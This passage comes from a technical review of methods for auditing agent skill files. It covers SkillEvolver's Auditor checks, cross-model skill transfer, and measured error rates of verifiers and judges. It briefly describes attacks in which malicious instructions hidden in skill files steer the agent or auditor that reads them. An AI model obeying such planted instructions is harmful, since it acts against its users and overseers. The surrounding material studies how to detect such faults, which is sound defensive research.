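| EPSG:4087 | 3,878.27 km | Yes |
| Web Mercator, a projection common in online maps | 4,152.56 km | No |

The test accepts an error of only 0.01 km, so an agent has almost no chance of passing with another method. Li and colleagues describe a failed run in which the agent used the great-circle formula and got 3,562 km. They blame a wrong coordinate for the plate boundary, but Zhang and Long's figures suggest that the choice of method accounts for nearly all of the difference.

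Part of the skill is sound advice for any task of this kind, because treating degrees as kilometres gives meaningless distances. The choice of EPSG:4087 is more debatable, because that projection preserves distances along the equator and along north–south lines but stretches east–west distances elsewhere. Here its answer is about 9% longer than the great-circle distance, which is closer to the real one. ClawHub's *earthquake plate calculation geospatial analysis*, an automated review of the skill, also notes that methods based on the curved surface may be better for global distances. EPSG:4087 is a reasonable convention for this task, and passing the test requires it.

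SkillEvolver's checks would probably not resolve the matter. The framing check might flag the skill's description, which mentions plate boundaries and earthquake data. But "EPSG:4087" would count as a matching string only if it also appeared in the training data, and the Auditor doesn't see the reference solution. An auditor could reasonably take the code for a public standard that any mapping expert might recommend.

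Varying the training task could even give false reassurance. If a developer changed the earthquakes and the plate but kept the same method of calculating the right answer, EPSG:4087 would pass every time and seem to be a permanent rule. To learn whether using it is good advice in general, the developer would need an independent measure of the true distance.

The best solution here is to change the prompt. Zhang and Long recommend that benchmarks state every scoring rule in the task, or clearly label tasks that depend on conventions found only in the skill. cxcscmu's *earthquake plate calculation*, another version of the prompt, asks for "GeoPandas projections" but doesn't name one. But if a company always reports distances in EPSG:4087, a skill would be a sensible place to record that convention. The skill could tell agents to use EPSG:4087 for the company's reports and great-circle distances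 elsewhere.

### The cost of removing a legitimate constant

A strict auditor might replace EPSG:4087 with a more general instruction to "choose an appropriate projection", but most agents would then probably fail the benchmark task again. In the invented spreadsheet skill, deleting 1.2 would make every agent look up the VAT rate, and an agent without internet access might guess.

Field names raise the same problem when an outside body sets them. One SkillsBench task uses the reports that large US investment managers file with the financial regulator. Each report identifies securities in a field called CUSIP, so a good skill might well mention it. The name would violate the check for matching strings because it has five characters and would appear in the training data. The check for missing derivation lets a value stay if there is evidence that it never changes, but the checks for literal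 values and matching strings state no such exception.

Several findings suggest that losing specific details can make skills less effective. Guo and colleagues saw pass rates drop when models rewrote expert skills without feedback. Li and colleagues found that some of the most helpful skills included scripts with already tuned default settings. *SkillRevise* describes a video-editing task that an agent solved without a skill but failed when given a general media-processing procedure. None of these studies tested an auditor that removes constants, so they don't show how often one would do harm.

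False rejections matter more when there are few chances to revise. SkillEvolver stops after two cycles, so an author that uses one to fix a harmless constant may leave a real fault in place. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each check flagged a skill or how often those flags were wrong.

An auditor could ask the author to add conditions to a constant instead of deleting it. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, supports this approach with four case studies. In two of them, the generated skill left out a condition that limited when a rule applied, such as the legal jurisdiction. *GDPevo* proposes that each rule should state what evidence triggers it, which parts of the output it changes and when it stops applying. The cases used different models and harnesses, so this is an untested suggestion. The invented skill would keep "divide by 1.2" for UK goods at the standard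 rate and tell agents to look up the rate for anything else.

Another option is to keep task-specific details out of permanent skills. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* proposes a system called GSO, which keeps only a general guide on how to write skills. For each new task, GSO uses the guide to write a temporary skill that names the actual files, functions and parameters, then discards it. A copied filename does no harm there, because the skill won't be used for any other task. But since GSO writes a new skill each time, there is no finished text to audit once and reuse.

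## Checking that another agent can use the instructions unaided

An instruction can be well supported by the runs and contain no copied values, yet be useless to an agent that can't see the author's session. Suppose the spreadsheet skill includes the instruction "clean the status column as before, then run total.py". "As before" refers to how the author cleaned the column earlier in that session. Other agents have no record of those steps, so the skill is not self-contained.

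### Where the auditor has to guess

An auditor is well placed to find such gaps because it hasn't seen the author's conversation either. If it has to guess how to clean the status column, so will the agents that load the skill. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask SkillEvolver's Auditor to check whether a fresh agent could apply the skill without the author's private reasoning.

But the Auditor knows more than a user would, since it also has the training data and four labelled traces. If one trace shows an agent trimming spaces from the status codes, the Auditor may work out what "as before" refers to and see no problem. A system could prevent this by auditing in two steps. The auditor would first read only the skill and the task, and list every point where it had to guess. It would then receive the traces for the checks that need them.

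Having a new agent use the skill is a stricter test than having one read it, because an agent that only reads may not notice that it is guessing. reSolve does this by giving a new agent only the frozen skill folder and the original task. The result still depends on how capable the new agent is.

### Steps that a stronger model supplies

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave the same published skills to strong and weak models. The tasks involved editing spreadsheets, answering questions about old US Treasury bulletins, and analysing data files. The strong models did better with the skills in every test, but the weak models did worse with them than without them in six of eight tests. These are the pass rates on the 200 spreadsheet tasks, where the skill was Anthropic's official one for Excel files:

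| Model | No skill | Original skill | Skill adapted for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 67.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 55.0% | 59.5% | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |

Lan and colleagues suspected that the strong models were taking steps the skill never mentioned. To find these steps, they had a model turn each trace into a list and give every step two labels: a general role, such as setup or validation, and a short name for the specific action. They then calculated the lowest cost of matching the strong agent's list to the weak agent's, keeping the steps in order. A step without a partner costs 1. A matched pair costs 0 if both labels agree, 0.5 if only the role agrees, 0.75 if only the specific name agrees, and 1 if neither does. For lists of m and n steps with a lowest cost of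 D, the difference between the two procedures is

D / (m + n)

In one example, two five-step runs had a cost of 4, which gives a difference of 0.40. That is large, because the difference between two lists of equal length can't exceed 0.5.

The missing steps were often checks. In one spreadsheet run, the weak agent stopped checking once the workbook had recalculated without errors. It didn't reopen the file to look at the cells it had changed.

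Lan and colleagues' system then wrote the missing steps into the skill, for example as a required check with a clear condition for completion. It made up to six rounds of edits and kept the version with the best results on 30 validation tasks. In all eight tests, the weak agents did better with the adapted skill than with the original or with no skill, though sometimes by less than two points.

The adapted skills also helped GPT-5.4. Its pass rate on the spreadsheet tasks rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the skill adapted for GPT-4.1-mini, and to 81.3% with the one adapted for GPT-5.4-mini. A score of 81.3% isn't possible on 200 tasks unless it is an average of several runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 had been taking the unwritten steps only some of the time. GPT-5.4 may also have learned something new from the edits, so we can't attribute the whole gain to clearer wording.

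These results suggest that a strong auditor's opinion of whether a skill is clear does little to predict how well a weaker agent will use it. A better test is to have the weakest model that will use the skill attempt the task, and compare its steps with those of a successful run. A failure does not always mean the text has a gap, since some tasks are too hard for a weak model however well the skill explains them.

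### How well skills carry over to other models

Several other studies moved finished skills from one model to another, with more encouraging results. CoEvoSkills, by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, tested skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 on six other models, whose pass rates rose by 35 to 44 percentage points. Their rates with the skills ranged from 43.1% for Mistral Large 3 to 65.0% for GPT-5.2, compared with 71.1% for Opus. GPT-5.2 reached 69.8% with skills it had written itself.

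One likely reason for the contrast with *Skill Transfer* is that CoEvoSkills tested each skill on the same task the system had developed it for. A skill written for one task can spell out nearly every step, while a general spreadsheet skill leaves more for the agent to work out.

In *OpenSkill*, skills written by Opus 4.6 also helped four weaker models. Skills from another system, AutoSkill, made those models perform worse than they did with no skills. The paper attributes this to the skills being too closely tied to Opus. But AutoSkill's skills hadn't helped Opus either, whose pass rate was 24.7% with them and 25.5% without, so they may just have been poor.

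*SkillAdam* (2026) measured how much of their performance skills retain when moved from GPT-5.5 to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Its own skills retained 81.3% of their score on average, compared with 76.2% for skills from a system called SkillOpt. Part of the loss would probably occur with any skill, because the smaller model is weaker.

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) tested many pairings of an author model with a user model and found that the author model's skill lowered the user model's performance in 25% of them. The share was 13% for spreadsheets and for software repair, but 47% for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 benefited from the skills of all five author models, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two Qwen models did worse on average.

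*WikiSkill* (2026) found that stronger models didn't always write better skills. It also suggests that transfer depends on whether a skill describes a general procedure or a workaround for one model's habits. An auditor that runs on the author's model may have trouble recognising such a workaround, because it has the same habits.

SkillEvolver's results don't establish how well its skills work for weaker agents. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout, apart from a few trial runs with GPT in Codex. Their held-out tests therefore show whether another session of the same model can use a skill.

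### Four checks on scripts and use

Four items on the Auditor's list concern whether an agent can find and run what the skill provides:

| Check | What counts as a violation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2b. Script bloat | A script has more than 200 lines | Skill folder |
| 5. Coverage | The task is mechanical, but the skill has no scripts | Skill folder and task |
| 8. Main action | The skill declares a main script, but puts background or constraints before the command that runs it | Skill text |
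| 9. Silent bypass | The skill declares a main script, but no agent ran it and most runs failed | Traces of agents that had the skill |

Zhang and colleagues class checks 8 and 9 as critical, but not check 5.

#### Oversized and missing scripts

A very long script usually reproduces the training solution, so an agent with a slightly different task has to work out which parts to change. The length limit is only a rough guide, since a 150-line script can be just as tied to one task, and a 450-line script may be a good tool for reading a complicated file format.

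Check 5 covers the opposite fault, where a skill lacks a script it should include. If every agent has to write the same code to convert a file, each one could get it wrong. The Auditor skips this check in "high-pass mode", which presumably applies when most runs already succeed without a script.

The paper-anonymising skill, with its missing helper script, shows how much this can matter. The first version correctly told agents to black out names with a PDF library, and warned them about curly quotation marks and rotated text in the margin, but they couldn't carry out the method without the helper, inspect_pdf.py. The second version restored it, and the score rose from 0.2 to 1.0. On five held-out runs, that means one pass became five. (The lower score is presumably that of the one-cycle version.)

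Zhang and colleagues write that this repair led to check 9, and they repeat the claim in their main results. However, their table defines check 9 as silent bypass, which is a different problem, because the agents didn't overlook a helper; there was none to run. Check 5 is closer, but it applies only when a skill has no scripts, so a folder with one script present and another missing would pass. It is therefore unclear whether any check would catch the same fault again.

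An ordinary program could catch some gaps by checking that every file named in the skill exists. If the text describes a method without naming the script it relies on, someone would have to try the method to find the gap.

#### The main action below the background

Check 8 came from a factory scheduling task, manufacturing-fjsp-optimization. The first version of the skill gave recipes for the parts of the task but didn't make clear which script to run first, and in the traces, agents got stuck there. The author moved the main script to the top of the skill, and the score rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

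The author found this fault in the traces, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the check afterwards. The case explains why the check exists, but doesn't show that the Auditor can apply it reliably. Zhang and colleagues also picked the case as an example of success, and don't report whether the second version included other changes.

For broader evidence on layout, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJuror*, compared two arrangements of the same content. A model merged each human-written SkillsBench skill into a single file, then split that file into a short main file with links to supporting files. Automated checks and a review looked for any change in content. GPT-5.4 then attempted 82 tasks five times under each condition:

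| | No skill | Single file | Short main file with supporting files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs passed, out of 410 | 119 | 172 | 189 |
| Different skill files or scripts used per run | – | 1.18 | 3.85 |
| Times per run that the agent acted on skill material | – | 1.33 | 3.92 |
| Share of skill use in the last third of the run | – | 8.5% | 15.5% |

Agents with the split version returned to the skill while testing and repairing their work, instead of reading it only once at the start. They used more files partly because the split version has more files to open. A model judged whether agents had acted on what they read, so that measure is less certain than the pass counts.

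The split version's pass rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher, with a 95% margin of error of 6.0 points, so the true effect could be zero. It did better on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and the same on 44.

The differences on single tasks were sometimes large. In a task about reproducing an AI training method, the main file directed agents to a reference document and they ran the project's test as they worked. Passes rose from none to five out of five. In a task about indexing a video tutorial, agents with the split version got stuck repairing script paths and dealing with slow speech recognition, and passes fell from five to two.

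Chen and colleagues suggest keeping everything in one file when a task depends on exact thresholds or output formats, because an agent may never open the file that contains them. Check 8 could create a similar risk. If the author moves the command to the top and the constraints below it, an agent may run the script and stop reading. *SkillJuror* didn't test the order of instructions within a file, so how often this happens is unknown.

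### Skills that agents never use

A skill can be correct, complete and well organised and still have no effect because agents ignore it. *@skills* (2026) points out that users don't notice when this happens, since the agent carries on without the skill. Even when an agent passes a test, it may have ignored the skill and solved the task unaided.

The Auditor needs traces of agents that had the skill installed to find silent bypass, because reading the skill can't show whether any of them ran the main script. The check therefore makes sense only from SkillEvolver's second cycle, when agents first have a skill.

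Even then, the traces predate the latest edit. Suppose no agent ran the script, so the author then moved it to the top of the skill. The old traces contain no call to the script, so an auditor who applied check 9 literally would reject the repaired version, even though only new runs could show whether the repair worked.

The check also needs every agent to skip the script. If each agent runs it with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all four skip it is

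(1 − q)⁴

Check 9 has only a 6% chance of finding a script that agents run half the time, and a 32% chance if they run it a quarter of the time. It can therefore find a script that agents almost never run, but will usually miss one that they run occasionally.

In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan to use 20,400 runs to measure much more precisely how often agents open skills. Before the main experiment, an agent must open the right skill in all 60 runs of each basic task, which is enough to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%. The study has no results yet.

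#### A repair to the description alone

As Lee and colleagues point out, editing a skill's instructions can't affect whether an agent opens it. That is why the virtualhome-agent-planning skill needed only its new description to go from 0.0 to 1.0. Agents had been writing their plans by hand, but after the repair, all five agents on the held-out task opened the skill.

Including the benchmark task's name seems to conflict with the framing check. The author added the name and the warning about notation at the same time, so it is unclear whether agents needed the name. Zhang and colleagues could find out by running the agents again with the warning but without the name.

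Check 9 might not have caught this case. It applies only to skills that declare a main script, and Zhang and colleagues describe this one as giving a general command for an existing planning program. If the skill declared no script of its own, every agent could ignore the skill without violating the check.

#### How often agents skip a skill

Recent agents often open the skills they have. In the tests by Chalef and colleagues, agents read a skill in 93% to 100% of runs. Li and colleagues found more variation with human-written skills on SkillsBench, where agents opened a skill in 99.2% of runs with GPT-5.5 in Codex, 68.2% with Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 57.9% with Kimi K2.6. Opus and Kimi still gained 18 and 21 percentage points from the skills, and Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the main obstacle. Finding it was a bigger problem in the runs with self-written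 skills that they examined.

Agents can also be inconsistent about reading a skill when they repeat the same task. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) ran each task five times. Agents read the skill in all five runs on 86% to 90% of the hotel tasks, and skipped it at least once on the rest.

An agent can open a skill and still not use it properly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents ignored or misapplied the guidance in 10.0% of cases where they had a skill. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically or missed a condition. Check 9 passes if the agent calls the main script, even on the wrong file.

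## How often an isolated verifier is right

Zhang and colleagues report no error rates for SkillEvolver's Auditor. They measure how well agents perform with the finished skills, which depends on the skills' author and the traces as well as the audit. The available figures come from related verifiers. Some test the files an agent produced, others judge a whole run, and a few read skill text as the Auditor does but look for different faults.

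### OpenSkill's verdicts on 84 tasks

The *OpenSkill* paper counts both kinds of error for its verifier, which never reads the skill and passes it if the author's output files pass every test. For 84 SkillsBench tasks, the paper compares these verdicts with the results of the benchmark's hidden tests. Its percentages correspond to the following counts, where "sound" and "faulty" refer to the hidden tests:

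| | Sound skills | Faulty skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier passed | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Verifier failed | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

The verifier passed 58 skills, of which 33 were sound, a precision of 56.9%. It passed 33 of the 41 sound skills, a recall of 80.5%. Both figures treat sound skills as the target, so neither shows the false acceptance rate, which matters most for a gate. That rate was 58%, because the verifier passed 25 of the 43 faulty skills. It rejected 8 of the 41 sound skills, a false rejection rate of 20%.

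If the verifier had accepted everything, its precision would have been 48.8%, so its judgement added about 8 percentage points. The link between its verdicts and the hidden test results is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.035), but with only 43 faulty skills, the 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate runs from about 43% to 72%. The paper concludes that the verifier tracks the true outcomes closely enough to gate skills on its own, which seems too generous given that it accepted more than half of the faulty skills.

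The labels describe results, which are an imperfect guide to the text. *SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capable agent can hide a fault in a skill by making up for it. Conversely, if the author left something out of the skill, OpenSkill's verifier could be right about the author's files and still count as wrong here.

These verdicts also come from the end of the repair loop, after repair has removed the faults that the tests can detect. The remaining faults tend to be ones the tests miss, so the same verifier might have caught a larger share of the faults in first drafts.

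The exact meaning of "sound" is uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, every test had to pass in all runs. That would make the average pass rate at least 48.8%, but the paper reports 43.6% and 42.1% for its two main agents, so one successful run was probably enough.

### Where the errors came from

The paper sorts the 33 wrong verdicts by cause:

| Error | Cause | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | Near miss: the outputs passed 81% of the hidden tests on average | 12 |
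| False acceptance | Partly correct: the outputs passed 52% on average | 11 |
| False acceptance | Entirely wrong: the outputs passed none | 2 |
| False rejection | Near pass: the outputs passed 89% to 97% of the verifier's own tests | 3 |
| False rejection | Infrastructure failure: the verifier couldn't write or run working tests | 5 |

Almost half of the false acceptances were near misses, where the benchmark gave no credit because one or more tests failed. If you count these skills as good enough, precision rises to 45 of 58, or 78%. Whether they are good enough depends on the work, since a wrong label on a chart may not matter but a wrong total in a tax return does.

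The partly correct outputs suggest a weakness in the tests. A typical case was a well-formed data file with wrong numbers. The verifier had checked the format and the range of values but hadn't worked out the right answers. The two entirely wrong outputs came from a search for similar chemicals and a code translation task, where the verifier lacked the knowledge to write a useful test.

The infrastructure failures occurred mostly on tasks such as security patches, build systems and mathematical proof software, which the verifier's Python tests didn't suit. Without these five tasks, the false rejection rate would be 3 of 36, or 8%. But a broken verifier rejects faulty skills as well as sound ones, so some of the 18 correct rejections may have been correct only by chance. The paper doesn't analyse them.

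The paper also reports that, in 15 sampled tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that the verifier's tests covered the purpose of 120 of the 135 hidden tests, or 88.9%. Many false acceptances are still possible because a skill must pass all of a task's hidden tests, which averaged nine per task. If the gaps fell at random, the chance of covering all nine would be 0.889⁹, or about 35%. The verifier can also write a test with the right purpose but the wrong expected value.

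### What a pass is worth

A verdict has to be read together with how common sound skills are to begin with. Let b be the share of skills that are sound before the check, t the share of sound skills that the gate accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. The probability that an accepted skill is sound is

b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

OpenSkill's rates are t = 0.805 and f = 0.581. Applied to authors of different quality, they give:

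| Sound before the check | Sound after a pass | Sound after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 49% | 57% | 31% |
| 80% | 85% | 65% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a skill is sound by t/f, which is only 1.38. A fail cuts those odds by slightly more than half, so a rejection from this verifier is more informative than an acceptance. The hypothetical gate with 20% false acceptances and 10% false rejections has a ratio of 4.5, so a pass from it would raise the probability that a skill is sound from 49% to 81%.

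In the last row, 80% of skills are sound, as they might be with a strong author, and nearly two-thirds of the skills that the verifier rejects are sound too. Discarding them would waste good work, and sending them back could lead the author to damage them while trying to fix them. A verifier that was useful with a weak author can therefore hinder a better one, even if its error rates stay the same.

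### Judges that see a whole run

*SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if an agent's run had succeeded without seeing the benchmark's own verdict. The judges saw the task, the trace of the run, the skills available to the agent, and the files it produced.

The runs came from SkillsBench. Han and colleagues started with 1,274, removed very long ones, and kept only tasks with both successful and failed runs. This left 681 runs of 50 tasks. They set aside 203 runs of 14 tasks for the evaluation and used runs of the other tasks for development. The published rates imply that 47 of the 203 runs had succeeded and 156 had failed, and that the judges accepted these numbers:

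| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 (47%) | 80 (51%) | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 (91%) | 124 (79%) | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 40 (85%) | 106 (68%) | 44.3% |
| Majority vote of these three | 40 (85%) | 109 (70%) | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a rubric for each task | 31 (66%) | 93 (60%) | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent that can inspect files | 38 (81%) | 105 (67%) | 43.8% |
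| The same agent with refined instructions | 34 (72%) | 71 (46%) | 58.6% |

A judge that rejected every run would have been 76.8% accurate, well above the best judge's 58.6%. Han and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. It is 50% for a judge that rejects everything and 63.4% for the best judge. GPT-5.2 scored 47.8% because it accepted a slightly larger share of failed runs than of successful ones.

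Access to the files made little difference by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 56.0% when it only read the case and 56.8% when it could open files and run tools. A skill for judging helped more. It has the agent write a plan of what to check and where to look, record what it finds, and only then give a verdict. Han and colleagues revised the skill using cases the judge had got wrong, and accuracy rose from 50.8% with the first version to 58.6% with the fourth. Compared with using no skill, the fourth version helped most on media tasks, raising accuracy from 33.3% to 70.0%, and made no difference on office work and robotics.

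This gain may be overstated. A revision could replace the current version only if it scored better on a fixed set of 36 development cases. The paper says these cases cover "all 14 task families", but the evaluation set has 14 tasks, and the development pool should contain the other 36. If the development cases came from the evaluation runs, the final accuracy would be somewhat inflated.

Even a weak judge can be useful when there are several candidates. Han and colleagues simulated a system that has ten runs of a task and delivers one that the judge accepts. Without a judge, 22.9% of delivered runs would succeed. The agent judge raised this to 33.9%, and its refined version raised it to 45.5%. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the rate stayed about the same. An auditor that rules on one skill at a time can't choose a better candidate, so it depends more on each verdict being right.

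Unlike skill auditors, the judges in these results decided whether a run had succeeded, and a run can fail even when the skill is sound. The judges were also older models, so today's strongest models may do better.

### Verifiers that read skill text

The figures are higher for a model that looks for security risks in the text itself. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) describes SkillAudit, which has Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan a skill for 21 kinds of risk, such as hidden instructions or access to passwords. To test the scanner, the researchers planted 186 risks in 29 skills.

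| Severity | Planted | Reported | Correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 66 | 72 | 64 | 97.0% | 88.9% |
| Medium | 50 | 67 | 48 | 96.0% | 71.6% |
| Low | 70 | 80 | 57 | 81.4% | 71.2% |
| All | 186 | 219 | 169 | 90.9% | 77.2% |

The scanner's recall of 90.9% means it missed about one in eleven faults. This is the closest published measurement to an error rate for SkillEvolver's Auditor. The scanner has an easier job than OpenSkill's verifier because it checks for listed patterns, which doesn't require the right answer to a task. Several of the Auditor's checks are similar, such as the search for filenames from the training data. But the Auditor must also decide whether a rule holds beyond the training task, and these figures are little evidence of how accurately it does that. Planted risks may also be more obvious than the faults that authors leave by accident.

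The 50 false alarms average 1.7 per test skill, which would be a serious problem for a gate that rejects a skill over any single finding. The scanner evidently raises fewer alarms on ordinary skills, since it found nothing in 128 of 226 public ones. All 29 test skills contained planted risks, so the experiment does not show how often such a gate would wrongly reject clean skills.

SkillSpec looks for faults in what a skill does. For each part of a skill, a model first uses the surrounding text to state what that part should do. The system then works out what the part does, with some or all of the stated purpose hidden, and compares the two. Hiding the purpose makes it harder for the model to read the intended behaviour into the code. In an audiobook skill, for example, the stated purpose is to join audio files into one, but the code also deletes the original files.

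Zhang, Kang and colleagues ran this system on 515 real skills and used a sandbox to test the possible defects it found. People then confirmed 763 defects in 239 of the skills. Precision was 61.2%, so roughly 480 of about 1,250 reported defects were false even after the sandbox tests. The system was consistently reliable on code, but the researchers call plain text a major bottleneck. This seriously limits auditing in general, because 72.6% of the 7,577 popular skills they examined contained only text files. Confirming reported defects also doesn't show how many the system missed.

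#### Faults that may not matter

A strict enough reader can find something wrong with almost any skill. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) applied 31 fixed rules to a sample of 10,000 skills and found that between 88.8% and 94.6% broke at least one, depending on how strict the thresholds were. A verifier that rejected a skill for breaking any of these rules would reject about nine in ten, including many that agents use without trouble.

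*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) argues that researchers lack a systematic account of how agents respond to inconsistencies in skills. SkillAudit provides some evidence for security risks. Its researchers gave agents tasks designed to trigger the risks its scanner had flagged. The tests confirmed 23% of the risks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, 37% with GPT-5.1 in Codex and 53% with GPT-5.4 in Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the risky action much more often than the others. Whether a verifier is wrong to reject a skill can therefore depend on which agent will use it.

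*SkillSecurer* (2026) reviews attacks in which malicious instructions in a skill file steer the agent that reads it. An auditor reading the same file could be steered in the same way.

### A narrow question and a tiebreak

Model verdicts can be very accurate when the question is narrow. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained agents on runs that had used a skill, then tested them without the skill. Some agents still cited the missing guidance, with phrases such as "according to the provided guide". The researchers used another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, to find these references.

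Two calls to the model judge each output independently, and a third decides if they disagree. One benchmark's prompt contains six decision rules, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The auditor must also quote the exact words it objects to, which makes its findings easy to check.

People agreed with 255 of 260 sampled findings, or 98.1%. To look for misses, Liu, He and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol re-examine 1,245 runs that the first model had cleared. It flagged five, and people confirmed all five. The resulting miss rate of 0.4% among cleared runs is a minimum, because people reviewed only the cases where the two models disagreed and so would not have counted a reference that both models overlooked.

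This check resembles part of a skill audit, because asking whether an output cites guidance missing from the context is much like asking whether a skill refers to a step it never explains. The SkillTV-Bench judges faced a far broader question and did far worse. The difference in scope probably explains much of the gap, although the models and materials differ too. The figures are for the whole protocol, so the contribution of the second and third calls is unknown.

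A verifier's high pass rate does not show that its verdicts are accurate. When Chen and colleagues rearranged human-written skills, they had GPT-5.4 check whether the content had stayed the same. It approved 965 of 968 items across 176 skills, and human reviewers accepted the remaining three. The 965 approvals are unconfirmed, and a model that overlooked every change in content would have approved at least as many.

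### Asking for a second verdict

Requiring two separate auditors to approve each skill would reduce false acceptances. With OpenSkill's rates and independent errors, both auditors would approve a faulty skill 34% of the time (0.581²), down from 58% with one auditor. However, they would also approve only 65% of sound skills, down from 80%.

If both auditors make the same mistakes, the second verdict changes nothing and false acceptance stays at 58%. Most real cases probably lie in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For two auditors that each miss a fault with probability p, the chance that both miss it is

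p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

The same formula gives the chance that both accept a sound skill, if p stands for that acceptance rate instead. The last column assumes that 49% of skills are sound at the start:

| Correlation | Faulty skills that pass twice | Sound skills that pass twice | Sound after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 65% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 73% | 60% |
| 1 | 58% | 80% | 57% |

More auditors bring diminishing returns. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics in which n auditors with correlation ρ are worth

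n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the total never exceeds two, however many auditors a developer adds. They cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

They also borrow a model from safety engineering. Suppose that a share γ of faults misleads every auditor of a certain type, and that each auditor misses any other fault independently with probability q. The chance that a fault gets past k auditors is then

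γ + (1 − γ)·qᵏ

If a shared weakness makes every auditor miss 40% of faults (γ) and each auditor independently misses 30% of the rest (q), one auditor misses 58% of faults and two together miss 45%. Adding more auditors with the same weakness can't bring the rate below 40%, but an auditor without it could. This is the main statistical argument for using a different model, though it depends on how much the models' errors differ. Even auditors with no shared parts can fail on the same hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

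#### Voting and vetoes

A majority vote makes things worse when each auditor is usually wrong about the case in question. Two calls with a tiebreak give the same result as a majority of three. If each call errs independently with probability e, the final error rate is

3e² − 2e³

If errors are independent, a majority vote of three calls lowers a 10% error rate to 2.8%, and the third call is needed only in the 18% of cases where the first two disagree. But voting strengthens whatever answer the judges tend to give, so a false acceptance rate of 58% rises to 62%. In SkillTV-Bench, where the judges tended to accept, the majority vote of three models accepted 109 failed runs, more than GPT-5.2 or Gemini accepted alone.

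*SelfEvoSkill* (2026) describes a stricter rule. Several evaluators compare runs with and without a skill, and a single report of harm blocks the update. If nobody reports harm, a check of the output files decides where possible, and a majority vote decides otherwise. This veto reduces false acceptances, but one evaluator's false alarm is enough to block a sound update. If five evaluators each raised false alarms independently on 5% of sound updates, they would block 23% of them.

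### Whether an auditor repeats its verdict

A false acceptance rate of 58% could mean that the auditor gives every faulty skill a 58% chance of passing, or that it always passes the same 58% of faulty skills and always rejects the rest. A second run of the same auditor would help only in the first case.

Repeating the audit on skills with known faults tells the two apart. In the coin-toss case, two runs would disagree on about 49% of the faulty skills. In the other case they would never disagree. If d is the share of faulty skills on which two runs disagree, and f is the false acceptance rate of one run, then requiring both runs to pass gives a false acceptance rate of

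f − d/2

If two runs disagree on 20% of faulty skills, a second pass lowers the miss rate from 58% to 48%. This calculation requires no assumption about why the runs make the same errors, so a developer can cheaply check whether repeat runs are worth paying for.

Fresh sessions of one model can vary a good deal. In two of Song's fresh Claude reviews, only 52% of the planted errors found by either review were found by both. But those reviewers listed errors instead of accepting or rejecting a skill, and two different lists can lead to the same verdict. An auditor can also be consistent but wrong, for example if it treats a copied status code as a fixed rule every time.

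### Correcting a count for known errors

Once you know an auditor's error rates, you can estimate how many skills in a batch are sound even though individual verdicts are unreliable. The method is standard in medical screening. If the auditor accepts a share a of the batch, the estimated share of sound skills is

(a − f) / (t − f)

where t and f are again the acceptance rates for sound and faulty skills. Suppose an auditor with OpenSkill's rates accepts 65 of 100 new skills. The estimate is (0.650 − 0.581) / (0.805 − 0.581), or 31%. Taking the verdicts at face value would have suggested 65%.

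When the auditor is weak, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the rates, because t and f are close together and the denominator is small. If the actual false acceptance rate were 50%, which is consistent with OpenSkill's small sample, the estimate would rise from 31% to 49%. The correction is also valid only if the auditor's error rates apply to the new batch, which is doubtful if its skills come from another author or contain other kinds of fault. And the result describes the batch as a whole, so it doesn't identify which of the 65 accepted skills are faulty.

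### How to measure an auditor

A direct test of SkillEvolver's Auditor would start with skills that people have checked and that work on held-out tasks. The researchers would plant one known fault in a copy of each skill, then audit both versions with the same task and traces. Planting one fault at a time shows which checks work. The spreadsheet example suggests how this could be done:

| Fault | Change to a sound skill | Clean case that looks similar |
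|---|---|---|
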